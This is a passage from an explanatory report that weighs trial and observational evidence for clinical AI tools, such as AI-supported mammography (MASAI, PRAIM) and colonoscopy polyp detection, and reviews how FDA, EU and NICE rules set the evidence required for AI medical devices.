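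A surrogate can stand in for a patient outcome only if an intervention that changes the surrogate also changes the outcome by a predictable amount. Predicting which patients do well is not enough. The best evidence for this is earlier trials of similar interventions in which larger effects on the surrogate went with larger effects on deaths. The link can fail if the intervention changes the surrogate through an unusual mechanism or affects patients in ways the surrogate does not measure.

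The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies, or camera examinations of the bowel, in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But a doctor may have a high rate because she inspects the bowel slowly and thoroughly, which also helps her find large or awkwardly placed growths.

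Suppose that one in 20 large adenomas would become cancerous, compared with one in 1,000 tiny ones. A doctor who becomes more careful might raise the adenoma detection rate, the surrogate outcome, by five patients per 100. If two of those five have large adenomas, this prevents about ten cancers per 10,000 patients. If software raises the rate by the same amount but finds only additional tiny adenomas, it prevents about 0.5 cancers per 10,000.

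A doctor's starting detection rate can also matter. *Evolution of colorectal cancer screening technologies and health economic evaluation* describes a Polish programme in which higher detection rates were associated with fewer later bowel cancers, but the association was statistically significant only for doctors whose baseline rate was below 26%.

### The first software for reading mammograms

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms in 1998. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. The evidence came from reader studies, in which researchers tested the software on stored images. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected mammograms taken before women were diagnosed with cancer. Of 115 cancers that a panel thought the original radiologist should have acted on, the program marked 89, or 77%. Medicare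 began paying extra for the software, and by 2008 radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The 77% would translate into detected cancers only if radiologists acted on the correct marks. Doctors find about four cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms. If the program makes one false mark per woman, a radiologist sees about 250 false marks for every cancer. The radiologist would have noticed most of those cancers without the program.

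Two large American studies compared mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection software. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which introduced the software between 1998 and 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009.

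| | Fenton: before the software | Fenton: after | Lehman: without the software | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the first study, specificity fell by a statistically significant amount and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity also rose, but that increase could easily be due to chance. In the second study, radiologists did no better with the software on any measure.

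Neither study was randomised, yet both are much more convincing than a comparison of patients whose doctors responded to an alert with patients whose doctors did not. A centre usually bought the software for all its patients, so a woman's own risk had little to do with whether the radiologist used it. Cancer registries recorded the cancers that radiologists had missed, so the researchers could calculate sensitivity. Fenton and colleagues also included centres that never introduced the software. Lehman and colleagues compared the same radiologists with and without it, and found that their sensitivity was lower with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Confounding could still have hidden a real benefit, but only by cancelling it almost exactly in two sets of records from different years.

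Today's software learns from millions of images and is far more accurate, so it may not fail as older programs did. But the old results show that a program can perform well on stored images and be used in most of a country's clinics without making radiologists better at finding cancer.

### MASAI: a trial of 105,934 women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomised them before anyone read their mammograms. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden.

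In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial therefore tested fewer readings and computer assistance together, so its results can't show the effect of either alone.

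The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and the detection ratio comes from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

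| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| All cancers so far | 420 (7.9 per 1,000) | 355 (6.7 per 1,000) | Ratio about 1.18 |
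| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | P = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | P = 0.88 |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial had a non-inferiority design, which suits a change that saves this much work.

### What the 12% means

Based on the ratio of 0.88, ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after the examination. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a breast radiologist who calls the reduction clinically relevant. Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026) describes "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

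The 12% decrease in interval cancers in the MASAI trial was not statistically significant. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance would produce a gap of at least this size about 41% of the time. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, just within the 20% margin that Gommers and colleagues had set in advance. The trial is good evidence that reading mammograms with AI support leads to no more than about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. AI may well reduce interval cancers, since 12% fewer is the best single estimate, but confirming a reduction of that size would take about 590,000 women per group, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

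ecancer's wording is wrong in another way. Interval cancers are only a small part of all breast cancer diagnoses, and doctors diagnosed 18% more cancers in the AI group overall.

The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), or of subtypes that tend to grow faster (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues rightly present these counts as descriptive. Even the last pair, which has the widest relative gap, has a confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.49 to 1.08, which includes no difference.

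### What interval cancers add

A woman with an interval cancer has usually noticed a symptom, so few of these cancers are overdiagnosed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes that they also tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, as expected from length bias. If the software only helped radiologists find harmless cancers, detection would rise and interval cancers would stay the same. Interval cancers would rise if a single radiologist missed dangerous cancers that a second would have caught, but MASAI makes a large rise unlikely.

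Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 extra cancers must be some mixture of chance, cancers that would have been found in a later screening round and cancers that would never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how much each contributed. If the difference in total cancers shrinks over the next rounds, it was mostly due to earlier detection (lead time).

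Sensitivity can't settle the question either, because overdiagnosed cancers raise it. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. That increase is over two-thirds of the reported improvement.

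*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant but argues that the extra cancers point to a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is more reassuring than a rise in cancers confined to the milk ducts would be. But lead time would be expected to produce the same pattern, and a small invasive cancer in a 74-year-old can also be overdiagnosed.

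More accurate software may not help with interval cancers. In the comparison above of two versions of a mammography model, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed (44.5% against 45.0%).

Sánchez points out that the MASAI researchers did not set out to measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis in any of their three analyses. They also tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Once every region does, researchers will have difficulty finding a comparison group for later rounds.

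### PRAIM: when radiologists choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) was a non-randomised study of 461,818 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the 119 radiologists, working at 12 sites, chose for each woman whether to use AI software. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer. The software came from Vara, which employed some of the researchers.

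The software tags examinations that look clearly normal. Its "safety net" alerts radiologists when they judge an examination unsuspicious but the model rates it highly suspicious, and shows them where to look again.

During the study, the research team learned that radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their list before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not zoom in on all four images at once, and because it was easier to discuss a suspicious case with colleagues if everyone had marked it in the same program. As a result, suspicious cases, and therefore cancers, accumulated in the control group.

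Eisemann and colleagues used simulations to find a method that could remove this bias, and replaced their planned analysis with overlap weighting. This method weights each woman by her estimated probability of having ended up in the other group, based on the pair of radiologists and whether the software had tagged the examination as normal. Examinations read by radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI viewer therefore get little weight, and the result mostly describes radiologists who switched between viewers.

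| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls for further tests, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls for further tests, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to 1.7%) |

Weighting more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and removed a rise in recalls, so the results depend heavily on it. A simpler calculation supports the direction of the change. Among women whose examinations the software had not tagged as normal, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. If both groups had the same proportions of tagged and untagged women, the gain in detection would be about 23%, although this calculation ignores differences between radiologists.

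Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting the safety net's alerts, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. This unweighted rate is close to the estimated gain of one per 1,000, although the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers without the alerts.

The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero. They estimated an effect of 0.8% and concluded that the radiologists' choices caused no remaining confounding. But the interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could have missed a bias half the size of the main result.

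Cancer detection rose by 29% in MASAI and 18% in PRAIM, with overlapping confidence intervals, and false alarms rose little or not at all in either study. Because the results agree, the increase in PRAIM, the German study, is unlikely to be mainly an artefact of radiologists choosing when to use AI. The studies tested different uses of AI, however, since MASAI had one radiologist instead of two read many of the scans, while PRAIM kept two for everyone.

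The extra cancers in PRAIM are more worrying, because 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in many women never will. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ rose by 68%, while the rise in invasive cancers (8%, confidence interval −4% to 21%) could be due to chance. Radiologists using AI found more low-grade invasive cancers and fewer high-grade ones. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis and planned two to three years of follow-up to count interval cancers. They also call for urgent efforts to put AI into screening guidelines, which detection counts alone cannot justify.

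### Polyps on a live video

In colonoscopy, AI draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall, while the doctor moves the camera. Doctors can remove most polyps on the spot, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as detect it early.

Randomised trials mostly show gains in the adenoma detection rate. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients. For the three systems with the best evidence, the rate was 15% to 26% higher with AI. Results from settings closer to everyday practice are weaker. The table compares two early trials that Sánchez cites with a trial in five outpatient practices, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, and an adjusted comparison of patient records, *Exploring the influence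 of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*.

| Study | Patients | Adenoma detection with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues, randomised | 685 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, randomised | 1,058 | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| Outpatient practices, randomised | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Adjusted comparison, not randomised | 17,604 | 29.5% | 27.3% |

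The third result could easily be due to chance. In the fourth, AI made no difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer (5.6% against 5.7%), and mainly added tiny ones. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people, found a significant gain in detection only among those who had tested positive for blood in their stool. The extra finds were again tiny, but guidelines then required more frequent follow-up examinations.

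The adenoma detection rate is least trustworthy as a predictor of later cancers when doctors already find many adenomas. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, doctors without AI found them in 40% of patients, while the Polish programme found a clear link with later cancers at rates below 26%. Finding more polyps also leads to more unnecessary removals. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, reports that doctors using AI remove 11% to 39% more growths that had no potential to become cancer.

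The same review found no randomised trial showing fewer bowel cancers or deaths with AI. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, from June 2026, found no evidence on cancers that appear between examinations. An editorial, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, describes ACCEPT, a large ongoing study, as a possible source of this evidence.

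In 2025, three guideline panels reached different conclusions from largely the same evidence about software that detects polyps during colonoscopy. AGA, the American gastroenterologists' association, made no recommendation for or against it. A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* used the same evidence review as AGA and recommended against routine use, as The Hospitalist (2025) reports. A European panel of endoscopists weakly recommended the software. All three expected any reduction in cancers to be small and uncertain, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the extra polyp removals and repeat examinations. A reliable estimate of how many cancers the software prevents might resolve that disagreement, but more trials of adenoma detection would not.

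### When the software is switched off

A screening tool might also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection AI in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

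In one study of colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before endoscopists began using AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age, sex and alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The researchers suspect that endoscopists who get used to AI marking possible polyps become less attentive without it.

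This is a before-and-after comparison, and the centres' workload also changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres filled the free slots with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the drop, and doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience lose a skill in three months. The patients may also have differed. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them, so the researchers could adjust for it only roughly.

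In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first period. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would fall both with and without AI, as it did. Loss of skill could produce the same pattern if it also affected examinations with AI. Regression to the mean probably contributed too, since the rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). A comparison with Polish centres that had no AI during the same months would have tested several of these explanations.

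Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists over 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
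| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment they kept no gain once it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes a drop as large as the one in the Polish study, but not a smaller one. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because the software and the outcome differed, and these experienced doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it did not help them. The study has no comparison group, but it was prospective, and it weakens the case that a few months of AI use damages an expert's skill.

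In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and two colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the task, and recommend regular practice with the AI switched off.

Radiologists may also rely too much on the software while it is running, and the evidence for this is more direct. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained far more AI errors than a real clinic would see, so the figures can't be used to predict how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice.

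If AI does erode unaided skill, it also distorts the many colonoscopy trials in which the same endoscopists use the software for some patients and not for others. In the later Polish period, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than without it, but 3.1 points lower than the same doctors achieved before the software was introduced. Randomising endoscopists instead of patients, and including some who never use the AI, would show which comparison better reflects AI's effect.

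## What regulators and health-technology assessors require

A company can sell a sepsis alert in the United States without showing that it helps patients live longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health's product based on its accuracy, because the law doesn't require data on deaths.

### Clearance by similarity

Moderate-risk devices usually reach the US market through a route called 510(k). The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must be as safe and effective as the old. For AI software, the comparison is mostly about accuracy. An alert that catches about as many cases as an older alert can pass even if nobody has shown that either one saves lives, and the next company can then use it as a predicate.

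A company whose device has no predicate can use the De Novo route, but must show directly that the device is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must supply clinical evidence. Few AI products take either route. According to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices by June 2024, of which 924 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and four through premarket approval. Of the 717 radiology devices with documents to check, 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively and 56 (8%) had been tested with a person using the software. The shortage of tests with users is more worrying, because a tool's effect depends so much on them.

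### Software the FDA does not review

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and its makers need not send the FDA any evidence. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as electrocardiogram tracings.
- It works from medical information such as notes, symptoms and single test results.
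- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace it.
- The professional can check the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA also says it won't enforce its rules against software that breaks the third condition only by offering a single recommendation, if just one option makes clinical sense. The guidance gives pairs of examples:

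| The FDA does not intend to enforce its rules | The FDA does |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks or strokes from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements |

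Whether the FDA regulates clinical software as a medical device often depends on how much time the clinician has. The FDA assumes that someone making an urgent decision can't stop to check the software's reasoning, so it still regulates alerts for sepsis or stroke as devices. It also regulates software that advises patients directly as a device.

The electrocardiogram warning tested in Taiwan would therefore need FDA review. An assistant like Penda's AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes and gives its reasons, might not need review, at least for routine visits. Software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results might not either. For such tools, the guidance recommends that companies give clinicians a plain description of the method, the data and the validation studies. Each doctor must then judge the evidence, and few will have time to read it.

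The FDA has been loosening its approach. Its 29 January guidance replaced a version it had issued three weeks earlier without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of public comment unusual for changes of this size, and quote the commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". A day after issuing the earlier version, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

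### Evidence from routine records

Companies that want to show a benefit can use hospital records, insurance claims or patient registries. FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) explains how the agency will judge these data. The legal standard is the same as for any other evidence, and the agency does not endorse a particular study design in the guidance.

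Much of its advice addresses the biases that undermined the observational studies of alerts. Companies should fix the protocol and analysis plan before they see any outcomes. Follow-up should start at a similar point in the illness for both groups, which helps prevent immortal time bias. Companies should also draw a causal diagram, with arrows connecting the device, the outcome and everything that affects either, including factors missing from the records.

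For a comparison like the one in the TREWS study, the causal diagram would have to include the doctor's suspicion of sepsis, with one arrow to the prompt response and another to survival. It would show antibiotics as a step through which the alert works, not as something to adjust for. The diagram would make it obvious to a reviewer that a measurement of the doctor's suspicion is missing, though it couldn't supply one.

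The FDA accepts this kind of evidence, and its staff have published 73 examples of authorisations from fiscal years 2020 to 2025 that used it. In one case described in the guidance, a foreign registry of a few hundred patients supplied the main clinical evidence for an implant that needed premarket approval.

### Three devices out of 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often companies test more than a device's accuracy. They covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. One program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name together with words such as "mortality" or "readmission". Another collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. The researchers then searched for papers citing those numbers and read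 the registry entries by hand.

The researchers found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%). Twelve devices had results on the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. The researchers classified the main outcome as accuracy or another surrogate in 28 trials, a process measure in three, and something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, in the other three. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 had 500 patients or fewer. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

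The title of Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper is an overstatement. The FDA writes its summary when it clears a device, so a review of these summaries easily misses later trials. MASAI, the Swedish trial of 105,934 women, tested a mammography program that the FDA had already cleared. The review would also exclude a trial that counted deaths as a secondary outcome. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed trials and that they had no comparison group of devices without AI, many of which also reach the market through 510(k). Some of the 1,357 devices don't need an outcome trial. If software only traces the outline of the heart on a scan, it may be enough to show that it traces as well as a technician.

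Even so, devices with randomised trials or patient-outcome evidence must be a small share of the total. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a review of 691 devices cleared through 2023, found that six had been tested in randomised trials and three had reported patient outcomes. That review also looked at evidence from the time of clearance, so it too misses later trials. The total keeps growing. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted 331 new authorisations in 2025, and *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) puts the number of devices at over 1,600.

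### England and the European Union

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on what is worth paying for. Its evidence standards framework for digital health technologies, revised in 2022, sorts products by what they do. Tier A covers software that helps run the service, such as staff rota systems. Tier B covers health information and symptom diaries. Tier C covers software that diagnoses, treats or guides care, which includes almost all clinical AI.

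NICE's evidence standards framework for digital health technologies expects more evidence for higher tiers. For the top tier, the 2019 version set a minimum of one good study with a comparison group, and named a randomised trial in a setting like the UK's as best practice. But it accepted diagnostic accuracy as an outcome, alongside symptoms and quality of life. In the 2022 version, NICE also asks for evidence from everyday use and an agreed plan to track performance.

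NICE can also recommend a product for use while its maker collects the missing evidence. In January 2025 it did so for four programs that help clinicians find fractures on X-rays. In 2023 it asked for more research on software used to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. A missed fracture is usually found within days or weeks, while a missed cancer may go unnoticed for months.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies decision software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. The software is usually class IIa, but it is class IIb if an error could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and class III if an error could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the maker's evidence, and the maker must keep collecting clinical data after release. Class III devices usually need a study in patients, called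 a clinical investigation. Makers must show a clinical benefit, but the regulation's definition includes outcomes "related to diagnosis", so good accuracy can be enough. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying these rules.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that a notified body must check. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) lists these duties as risk management, testing, suitable data, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. None of them requires a developer to show that its system improves patient outcomes.

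### Risk, reversibility and evidence

The FDA may move towards grading evidence by risk for generative AI devices. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) proposes considering how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The table shows what current frameworks require. The EU class for each example is inferred from the wording of the regulation.

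| Tool | What an error could do | FDA | EU | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for a chronic illness for a doctor to consider | Little at first, and the doctor can change course at the next visit | Nothing, if the software meets the four conditions | Class IIa: clinical evaluation, which may rest on accuracy | Tier C |
| Recommends an acne cream to a patient | Irritation, which usually fades when the patient stops | A device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce its rules | Class IIa | Tier C |
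| Marks possible cancers on a mammogram | A cancer found late, or treatment that nobody can undo | Usually accuracy similar to an earlier device | Class IIb | Tier C: accuracy can count as an outcome |
| Warns of sepsis | Death within hours | Usually accuracy similar to an earlier device | Class IIb or III | Tier C |
| Controls treatment of a life-threatening illness in a new way | Death before anyone can step in | Premarket approval with clinical evidence | Class III: usually a study in patients | Tier C: controlled study, ideally randomised |

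In the US, the evidence regulators require depends more on whether a similar product already exists than on whether an error can be undone. A sepsis alert and a mammography program must meet much the same standard, although a nurse has hours to correct a missed sepsis case, while a radiologist may get another chance at the next screening round.

### When the software changes

Vendors update their software, sometimes before a trial of it has finished. Under the usual US rules, a significant change to a device needs a new submission. In 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

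These tests usually measure accuracy, so the plan doesn't reveal whether a trial's result still holds. A hospital can get some idea by running both versions on the same patients and counting how often they disagree. Take the earlier example in which an alert changes care for 100 of every 1,000 patients and prevents ten deaths. If the new version flags 90 of the same patients and ten others, and staff respond as before, at worst the ten dropped patients lose their benefit and the ten new ones gain nothing. The alert then prevents nine deaths instead of ten. If the versions agree on only 30 patients, it might prevent as few as three, and the old trial is a poor guide. (This ignores any harm to the newly flagged patients.)

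Moving a model to a new hospital can matter as much as updating it. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a test of Epic's sepsis model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Before switching on an alert, a hospital can check its accuracy in silent mode, with the alerts hidden from staff. Measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 250 patients with the condition if the expected figure is 80%. If 2% of admissions have the condition, that means about 12,300 admissions, or about seven months at a hospital with 20,000 a year. Silent testing wouldn't show whether nurses will respond to the alerts.

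### Monitoring after release

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, and how to detect and correct changes in that performance over time. The request built on a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisers, according to an FDA announcement. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that, in the request, the FDA treats ongoing monitoring as increasingly relevant. The request created no duties. The agency has since hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to develop a surveillance system, Yesil reports.

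Companies must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These reports can reveal that a program crashed or mixed up two patients, but probably not that it missed a patient with sepsis, because staff may never learn that it should have alerted them.

Accuracy figures can mislead after launch too, because a useful alert prevents some of the events it predicts, and those correct predictions then look like false alarms. One remedy is to withhold the tool from a small randomised group. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 flagged patients a year and hides the alert for a random 5% of them. If 14% of patients die without the alert and 10% die with it, there is roughly a 70% chance of detecting the difference within a year. The patients whose alerts were hidden also provide data unaffected by the alert, which can be used to measure accuracy and retrain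 the model.

About 20 of those 500 patients would die because the alert was hidden. As with any silent control group, hiding it is easier to defend when there is real doubt about whether it helps, for instance after a new version or a change in care. A single hospital with 1,000 flagged patients a year would learn almost nothing, because only 50 would be in the hidden group. The FDA's guidance on routine records allows randomised designs of this kind but doesn't require them.

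### How much to demand

Abulibdeh and colleagues, who include the intensive care doctor Leo Anthony Celi, want much stricter rules. Their best argument concerns incentives. Investors value a start-up for its FDA clearance, and insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves outcomes. A trial costs the company money and might show that the product doesn't work, so few companies will run one unless they have to. They propose three stages:

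1. Before clearance, companies test the software on stored data from varied patients.
2. Around clearance, they follow at least 500 patients prospectively, to check safety and whether staff can use the tool.
3. After clearance, they run trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and outcomes that matter to them.

The proposal allows only limited use before the outcome trial. Its figure of 2,000 patients would be about enough for the trial of flagged ward patients in the earlier example, but far too few for a trial of everyone on the ward.

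Kaul and Khurshid support part of this case with a different argument. Doctors learn during residency by seeing what happens to their patients. Large medical language models learn mostly from papers, guidelines and exam questions, and among the models they surveyed, only a few small ones trained on patients' records had learned from actual treatment outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid want outcome data used in both training and testing, so that AI can eventually help write clinical guidelines instead of only quoting them. But they don't call for compulsory trials, and they count observational databases as a good source. Because of confounding, a model trained on such records could easily learn, wrongly, that digoxin kills patients with heart failure.

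Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that device rules discourage the makers of record systems from adding useful AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to helpful tools, though it says that rules can be too strict or too lax. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that software may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. For example, the Kenyan trial of AI Consult tested a model from 2024 and reported in 2026.

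If software would prevent one death per 1,000 patients and be used for 500,000 patients a year, each year of delay would result in 500 preventable deaths. If it instead caused one death per 1,000, each year of early use would result in 500 additional deaths, which may go unnoticed without a comparison group.

Some trials are slow, but others are quick. MASAI took almost five years from its first patient to its results on interval cancers, because such cancers take two years to appear. The Kenyan trial enrolled more than 9,000 patients in about three months and followed each for two weeks. When a health system can't install a tool everywhere at once, it can randomise the order of installation, as in a stepped-wedge trial, without making any hospital wait longer than it otherwise would. Compulsory trials before any use make most sense where errors are deadly and hard to notice. For other tools,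 requiring a randomised rollout would address many of both sides' concerns.

Regulators have not settled what they will require. The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

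### Acne prescriptions in Utah

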